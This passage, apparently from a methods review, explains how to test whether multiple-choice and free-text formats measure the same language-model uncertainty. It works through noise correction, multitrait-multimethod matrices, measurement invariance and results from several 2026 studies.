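For a right-or-wrong answer, $q$ in the same expression is 1 or 0, so one analysis can combine models whose probabilities are available with models whose probabilities are not. In simulations that started with 100 models scored right or wrong, adding 50 models with probabilities improved the item estimates slightly more than adding another 100 scored right or wrong.

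The method assumes that both types of score have the same average for a given ability and question. This assumption failed when Takayama and Shimizu combined MMLU results from two public leaderboards, one with option probabilities and one with right-or-wrong scores. The 22 models on both leaderboards tended to look more able on the right-or-wrong one. Most of the difference seems to come from scoring. A model that gives the right option a probability of 0.6 receives 0.6 on the first leaderboard, but receives 1 on the second because its most probable option is always taken as its answer. When the researchers scored the most probable option on both, the average results were much closer.

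Both leaderboards used multiple choice, so a change in scoring alone produced a difference that could be mistaken for a format effect. Reasoning creates a similar mismatch, because the probability a model assigns to a letter when prompted without reasoning may differ from the probability that it chooses that letter after reasoning.

This method could compare formats using the correct option's probability in multiple choice and, for open-ended questions, the share of correct answers among many samples drawn from the model's own probabilities. Both estimate how likely the model is to answer correctly, and the fit would give each question a slope and a difficulty in each format. Neither is a confidence score, because a model that puts 0.95 on a wrong option and one that spreads its probability evenly over twenty options can both give the correct option 0.05, and the method would treat them as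 the same.

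## How to test whether two formats measure the same uncertainty

DIF analysis compares many models on one question at a time. Uncertainty researchers more often have a few models and thousands of questions, so they can instead compare each model's scores in the two formats across questions. If the questions that leave a model unsure in multiple choice also leave it unsure in free text, the two scores have something in common. How closely they should agree depends on how noisy each score is and on what else could make them agree.

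### A matched-format study

A study of this kind has six steps.

1. Choose questions that have one right answer and make sense without a list of options. People should screen them before any model answers, so that the results cannot influence the choice.
2. Write four versions of each question: with and without options, and each of those with and without reasoning first. Keep the question text, the instruction about the length of the reply and the request for confidence the same throughout. Kim and Kang found that an instruction to be brief changes token confidence by itself.
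3. Fix the grading rule, and decide what the score is about. If a model picks Canberra from a list but writes "Sydney" in free text, its two confidence scores concern different claims and have no reason to agree. Uncertainty scores avoid this because they describe the question. Confidence scores need a separate analysis of the questions where the model gave the same answer in both formats, which will tend to be the easier ones.
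4. Collect every measure in every version. A study that takes token confidence from multiple choice and semantic entropy from free text changes the measure along with the format.
5. Take at least two readings of each measure in each version.
6. Compare the scores across questions, one model at a time.

The two readings in the fifth step should differ in something that ought not to matter, such as the order of the options or the wording, because running the same prompt twice returns the same token confidence. Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, generated seven rewordings of each mathematics problem and measured how often a model's answers matched. Qwen3-8B answered one problem about complex numbers correctly in its original form but got only two of the seven rewordings right. Moving the options into a table was enough to make it choose a wrong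 one. A researcher who used one wording per format could easily mistake this instability for a format effect.

The sixth step matters because averages can agree even when individual scores do not. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with token confidence in 30 models. The correlation was 0.48 between scores averaged for each combination of task, model and prompt, but the mean correlation across individual questions was only 0.135. Some models are more confident than others on both measures, which makes the averages correlate but does not help anyone decide which answers to trust.

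### Correcting for noise

Suppose that a model's scores on 200 questions correlate 0.45 between multiple choice and free text. Write each score as a stable part plus noise:

$$X = T_X + e_X, \qquad Y = T_Y + e_Y$$

The reliability of $X$, written $r_{XX}$, is the share of its variance that comes from the stable part. The correlation between two equivalent readings estimates it. If the noise in each format is unrelated to everything else, the observed correlation is the correlation between the stable parts, reduced by the noise in both:

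$$r_{XY} = r_{T_X T_Y}\sqrt{r_{XX}\,r_{YY}}$$

With reliabilities of 0.75 and 0.60, solving for the correlation between the stable parts gives

$$r_{T_X T_Y} = \frac{0.45}{\sqrt{0.75 \times 0.60}} = 0.67$$

Noise therefore explains some but not all of the gap between 0.45 and 1. It could explain the whole gap only if the reliabilities were much lower, for example 0.45 in each format.

A researcher can check the correction by averaging several readings per format. Averaging $k$ readings raises a reliability of $r$ to $kr/(1+(k-1)r)$ (the Spearman–Brown formula), so four readings per format would raise 0.75 to 0.92 and 0.60 to 0.86. If the correction is right, the observed correlation should then rise from 0.45 to about 0.60. If both formats had the same stable part, the correlation between the averaged readings would be about 0.89.

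The correction rests on four assumptions:

- The noise in one format is unrelated to the noise in the other. If a confusing wording appears in the first reading of both formats, it pushes both scores the same way and the corrected figure comes out too high.
- The repeated readings vary by all of the relevant noise and nothing else. Identical reruns of token confidence give a reliability of 1, so the correction does nothing. Rewordings that change the question make reliability look too low, and the corrected correlation can then even exceed 1.
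- The relation between the scores is roughly a straight line. Stated confidence that bunches at 95%, or token confidence pressed against its minimum of 0.25, breaks this assumption.
- The reliabilities come from the same model and the same questions. On an easy test where confidence hardly varies, the same amount of noise gives a lower reliability.

The correction also increases sampling error. With 200 questions, the 95% interval around a correlation of 0.45 is 0.33 to 0.55 before correction and 0.49 to 0.83 after. The corrected interval doesn't account for error in the reliability estimates. *Throwing Out the Bathwater but Keeping the Baby* (Marsh, Guo and colleagues, 2026) recommends fitting one statistical model to several indicators of each property. This estimates the noise and the corrected correlations together, and gives a standard error for each comparison.

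### Agreement, distinctness and outside evidence

A corrected correlation of 0.67, or even of 1, does not show what the two formats share. *Convergent and Discriminant Validation by the Multitrait-Multimethod Matrix* (Campbell and Fiske, 1959) sets out further criteria for psychological tests and places reliability and validity on one continuum. Reliability is agreement between very similar ways of measuring a property, and validity is agreement between very different ways. Comparing two orders of the same options is near the reliability end, and comparing multiple choice with free text is closer to the validity end.

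Agreement between different methods is convergent evidence. A measure has discriminant evidence when it doesn't correlate highly with measures of something else, and psychologists have rejected tests for lacking it. For example, "What is the capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country (Tbilisi) or the American state (Atlanta). A model that gives each answer half the time has an entropy of 1 bit. So does a model that, when asked for the capital of Australia, answers "Canberra" half the time and "Sydney" half the time. The first model's entropy may come entirely from the ambiguous question rather than from missing knowledge. A score meant to detect missing knowledge should respond to the second case and not the first.

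Criterion evidence relates a score to something outside the model's own uncertainty. The obvious criterion for a measure of lack of knowledge is whether answers are correct, while a measure of ambiguity could be compared with disagreement among people. *In the Eye of the Beholder* (2026) uses human disagreement to study models that judge whether a statement follows from a text or an image. It measures people's uncertainty in two ways, by the entropy of their labels and by their lack of confidence in those labels. Across both measures, the median rank correlation with a model's entropy was 0.235 for text and 0.147 for images.

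*LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) reports similar correlations, 0.20 to 0.24, for four language models that labelled the emotions in short texts. RoBERTa, an older and smaller model fine-tuned on the task, reached 0.47, so noise in people's labels can't be the only reason the language models scored so low. Both tasks used fixed sets of labels, so neither result shows how well entropy in free-text answers correlates with ambiguity.

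### A matrix of traits and formats

Campbell and Fiske describe every test as a "trait-method unit", which combines a property to be measured with a procedure that also affects the score. To separate the effects of trait and method, a researcher needs at least two traits, at least two methods, and a table of the correlations between all the resulting scores, called a multitrait-multimethod matrix. Here the traits can be lack of knowledge and ambiguity, and the methods can be question formats.

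Each question then needs two scores per format. One way to get them is to write out the possible readings $c$ of the question, have the model answer each clarified version, and split its total entropy:

$$H(a \mid x) = \underbrace{H(a \mid x) - \sum_c P(c)\,H(a \mid x, c)}_{\text{ambiguity}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_c P(c)\,H(a \mid x, c)}_{\text{lack of knowledge}}$$

Here $P(c)$ is the weight of each reading, and $H(a \mid x)$ is the entropy of the weighted mixture of the answer distributions for the clarified versions. Clarification removes the whole bit of entropy for the model that alternates between Tbilisi and Atlanta, so all of that model's uncertainty comes from ambiguity, but it removes none for the model that alternates between Canberra and Sydney. The two scores should come from separate samples, because chance errors in a shared sample would make them correlate artificially.

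The figures in the matrix below are invented. They are correlations across questions, with reliabilities in brackets. The two knowledge scores are those from the worked correction.

| | Knowledge, multiple choice | Ambiguity, multiple choice | Knowledge, free text | Ambiguity, free text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, multiple choice | (0.75) | | | |
| Ambiguity, multiple choice | 0.50 | (0.70) | | |
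| Knowledge, free text | **0.45** | 0.20 | (0.60) | |
| Ambiguity, free text | 0.15 | **0.30** | 0.35 | (0.65) |

The bold figures are the convergent correlations, between measures of the same trait in different formats. Campbell and Fiske first ask whether these are clearly above zero and large enough to be worth pursuing. With a few hundred questions, 0.45 and 0.30 are clearly above zero. They also exceed the correlations between different traits in different formats, 0.20 and 0.15, as the test requires.

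The matrix mostly fails the next requirement, that two measures of one trait should agree better than measures of different traits that share a format. In multiple choice, knowledge and ambiguity correlate 0.50, more than either trait correlates with itself across formats. Noise does not explain the failure, because after correcting for it, the two traits still correlate more within multiple choice (0.69) than knowledge (0.67) or ambiguity (0.44) does across formats. A researcher with these results should conclude that the format contributes a good deal to the multiple-choice scores, and should not treat them as separate measures of knowledge and ambiguity.

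Campbell and Fiske's last requirement is that the traits correlate with one another in the same pattern in every format. Two traits give only one correlation per format, so testing for a pattern requires a third trait, such as the number of valid answers.

Real matrices can look much worse than this one. Campbell and Fiske reproduce data from 1934 in which classmates rated children's courtesy, honesty, poise and school drive, and a word-association test measured the same four traits. Ratings of different traits correlated 0.63 to 0.78, while the two measures of the same trait correlated 0.10 to 0.16.

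Besides question format, the way a model expresses its uncertainty can affect the measurement. *Different Facets of Verbalised Overconfidence* (2026) describes scenarios in which a model should have been uncertain. The model wrongly expressed certainty in 14% of them when it answered in words, 27% when it could abstain, and 80% when it gave a number. If a matrix used numbers for multiple choice and words for free text, this difference would look like an effect of question format.

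Answer options can also change the trait being measured. If a question asks for the capital of Georgia, the options Tbilisi, Batumi, Kutaisi and Rustavi show that it means the country. To keep the ambiguity, the researcher has to include both Tbilisi and Atlanta and decide beforehand how to grade each.

### Levels of measurement invariance

Even when two formats measure the same property, a score of 0.7 may represent different amounts of it in each. Psychologists study this as measurement invariance. A measure is invariant if people with the same amount of the property have the same distribution of scores, whichever group they belong to. Differential item functioning (DIF) is a failure of invariance in a single item. In *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead*, Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2026) use measurement invariance to argue against treating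 a language model's score on a human personality test as a measure of personality.

For formats, let $\xi$ be the model's uncertainty about a question, and let $X_{mf}$ be the score that measure $m$ gives in format $f$:

$$X_{mf} = \alpha_{mf} + \lambda_{mf}\,\xi + \varepsilon_{mf}$$

The slope $\lambda$, or loading, is how much the score changes with uncertainty $\xi$, and the intercept $\alpha$ is the score when $\xi$ is zero. Each level of invariance adds a condition to those of the previous level.

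| Level | Equal across formats | What a researcher may compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | Which measures reflect $\xi$ | The general structure, but no amounts |
| Metric | Slopes | Differences between questions, and relations with other variables |
| Scalar | Intercepts | Average uncertainty in each format |
| Strict | Noise variances | The spread and correlations of raw scores |

Two formats can fail a level and still measure the same thing. In the guessing model used earlier, listing four options raises the intercept of calibrated confidence to 0.25 and cuts its slope to 0.75, but the score still depends only on the language model's knowledge.

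The analysis can miss such a change if it affects every measure equally. If token confidence, stated confidence and sampling agreement all shrink to 0.75 of their former range, a model with equal slopes and smaller differences in $\xi$ fits the data just as well. This is the anchor problem from DIF, so the researcher has to assume that at least one measure stayed the same.

Three measures per format are too few to test whether they reflect one property, because a single-factor model can exactly reproduce almost any set of correlations among three measures. Four measures make a test possible. Since the same questions appear in both formats, the model should also allow each measure's errors to correlate across formats. For instance, stated confidence will cluster on the same few numbers in both.

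### Agreement between stated confidence, token confidence and entropy

None of the closest published studies carries out the whole design, but three from 2026 cover parts of it. Zhang and colleagues correlated stated confidence with two internal measures, token confidence and entropy, in Qwen2.5-14B. They tested 16 settings, using two prompts for each of eight classification tasks. The correlation with token confidence was positive in 15 settings and averaged 0.35. The correlation with entropy, reversed so that higher values mean more certainty, was negative in 11 settings and averaged −0.11.

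Zhang and colleagues take this to mean that token confidence and entropy reflect different internal views of reliability. However, they compared the two measures with different stated scores. They compared token confidence with the model's rating of the answer it had chosen, and entropy with the average of its separate ratings of every option. If a model's ratings of four options add up to 100%, their average is always 25%, however uncertain the model is. If the model gives high ratings to several plausible options, the average rises along with the entropy, and the correlation comes out negative, as it mostly did.

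In the QQP task, a model judges whether two questions mean the same thing. Because there are only two options, entropy falls steadily as the probability of the more likely one rises, so token confidence in that option and reversed entropy must rank the items identically. Yet the correlations with the first prompt were 0.58 for token confidence and −0.36 for reversed entropy. Most of that difference must therefore come from the stated scores.

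The same researchers also correlated stated confidence with reversed semantic entropy on two open-ended datasets. For ten instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models, the correlations averaged 0.40 on TriviaQA and 0.08 on the conversational CoQA. On the classification tasks, the correlation between stated and token confidence averaged 0.17 in instruction-tuned models. The two open-ended averages differ more from each other than either does from the classification average, so these figures can't isolate an effect of format.

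### Agreement with problem difficulty

Bao, Cui and colleagues compared uncertainty signals from a model with problem difficulty, which they measured by the share of other models that got the problem wrong. They used 500 problems from HARP, where models choose a letter, and 500 from E2H-AMC, where they write an answer. The table gives the mean rank correlations between the signals and difficulty.

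| Signal | HARP (letter) | E2H-AMC (written answer) |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreement among rewordings | 0.532 | 0.557 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.509 | 0.508 |
| Solution length | 0.573 | 0.489 |
| Stated uncertainty, 0–100 | 0.386 | 0.293 |
| Mean token entropy | 0.236 | 0.262 |

The signals rank in roughly the same order on both tests, and the first three were still related to difficulty among problems the model had solved. But the tests differ in their problems as well as their format, and the number of models varies by row.

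The criterion is also noisier on HARP than on E2H-AMC. When Bao and colleagues (2026) split their eight reference models into two groups of four in every possible way, the median correlation between the groups' difficulty rankings was 0.463 on HARP and 0.818 on E2H-AMC. By the Spearman–Brown formula, that implies reliabilities of about 0.60 and 0.89 for the seven models behind each difficulty score. Correcting for this noise alone raises the figure for disagreement among rewordings from 0.532 to about 0.69 on HARP and from 0.557 to about 0.59 on E2H-AMC. The written format had a small advantage before the correction, and the letter format has a larger one after it. The correction is rough because it treats the reference models as interchangeable, but it shows that an uncorrected comparison can easily favor the wrong format.

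Any two measures that track question difficulty will correlate, so agreement between two formats could come from difficulty alone. Even solution length, which nobody intends as a measure of confidence, does about as well as the best uncertainty measures. Suppose that scores in two formats have a correlation of 0.45 with each other, and that each has a correlation of 0.50 with difficulty. With difficulty held constant, the correlation between the formats falls to 0.27.

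### Changing the source of uncertainty

*Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues, 2026) reverses the design of a format study by varying the reason for the uncertainty while keeping the format, subject and approximate answer length fixed. GPT-5 took questions with several valid answers and wrote three versions of each: one with a single right answer, one that accepts any item from a list (such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War"), and one that lacks a detail needed to answer it. People checked and often edited the results, which left 539 sets of three.

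Three models answered each question in one sentence. The table shows the prediction rejection ratio, which is 1 for a perfect ranking and 0 for a random one.

| Model and measure | One right answer | Several valid answers | Clear and ambiguous mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, sequence likelihood | 0.594 | 0.585 | 0.502 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, semantic entropy | 0.611 | 0.640 | 0.529 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, stated confidence | 0.427 | 0.201 | 0.372 |
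| Gemma 3 12B, sequence likelihood | 0.564 | 0.461 | 0.392 |
| Gemma 3 12B, semantic entropy | 0.605 | 0.484 | 0.432 |
| Gemma 3 12B, stated confidence | 0.437 | 0.338 | 0.460 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, sequence likelihood | 0.539 | 0.550 | 0.394 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, semantic entropy | 0.533 | 0.530 | 0.391 |
| Qwen2.5 14B, stated confidence | 0.572 | 0.400 | 0.556 |

Goloburda and colleagues argue that measures based on likelihood or agreement should be less reliable when a question has several valid answers, because the model spreads its probability over all of them. In these results, semantic entropy and sequence likelihood performed much worse only in Gemma, whereas stated confidence performed worse in all three models. The ratio depends only on how a measure ranks the questions, so the spread doesn't lower it if uncertainty rises by a similar amount on every question in the set. The spread would lower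 the ratio more in a test that mixed questions that have one valid answer with questions that have several.

The last column suggests that stated confidence responds to ambiguity better than the other two measures do in Gemma and Qwen. But the column also reflects how well each measure detects wrong answers to clear questions. A response to an ambiguous question counted as correct only if the model asked for clarification or declined to answer, and the models asked for clarification in at most 3.5% of cases, so nearly every ambiguous question counted as an error alongside the wrong answers to clear ones.

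If these question sets had matched multiple-choice versions, researchers could use them to fill in the matrix above with real data. The sets already manipulate the traits without relying on the model's own scores, which most format studies do not do.

### One uncertainty or several

On one view, a model has a single degree of uncertainty about a question, and each format measures it on a different scale with different noise. Zhang and colleagues propose a version of this view for stated confidence, which they call a lossy channel. If a model states "95%" for many different internal states, its stated score will correlate weakly with token confidence even when both start from the same information. In their data, models whose stated scores were more spread out tended to show higher correlations. The results on difficulty also fit this view because quite different signals followed the same criterion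 on both tests.

The opposing view is that the two formats measure different things. Multiple choice measures the chance that the model picks the right option, while free text measures the chance that it produces a right answer. A tempting distractor lowers the first chance but not the second, so even perfect scores would rank some questions differently. This view fits the audio study, where the best measure changed with the format, and the poor transfer of probes from multiple choice to free text. Bao and colleagues (2026) themselves caution that their signals need not measure a single underlying belief.

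Part of the dispute is about what the score is for. Someone measuring knowledge will regard a distractor's effect as contamination, while someone predicting success on a multiple-choice test needs the score to include it. Campbell and Fiske observed the same of human tests, where a response habit that one tester wants to remove can be the trait another wants to measure. Marsh and colleagues accordingly treat the "method" as possibly worth studying for its own sake.

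The rest is empirical, and these results would help to decide it:

| Test | Favours one uncertainty | Favours separate targets |
|---|---|---|
| Corrected correlation between formats, at equal difficulty | Close to 1 | Well below 1, however many readings go into each score |
| Predicting errors in free text | Multiple-choice scores do as well as equally reliable free-text scores | Free-text scores do better |
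| What remains stable in one format after removing the shared part | Predicts nothing about correctness | Predicts correctness in that format |
| Giving the model a relevant fact | Both scores move together, after allowing for scale | The scores move by unrelated amounts |

A common factor would not by itself show that the formats measure the same uncertainty. Kearns found that the dominant factor behind many models' benchmark results seemed to be a proxy for model size. Difficulty or answer length could similarly produce a common factor across questions, so the first test holds difficulty constant.

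The third test can also have an outcome that neither view predicts. A corrected correlation of 0.67 means that the formats share about two-thirds of their stable variance, if both contain equal amounts of it. If the remaining third in a format helps predict correctness in that format, the format measures uncertainty that the other does not. If it predicts nothing, like a preference for the letter A, it is a bias of the format, and averaging repeated readings in the same option order won't remove it.
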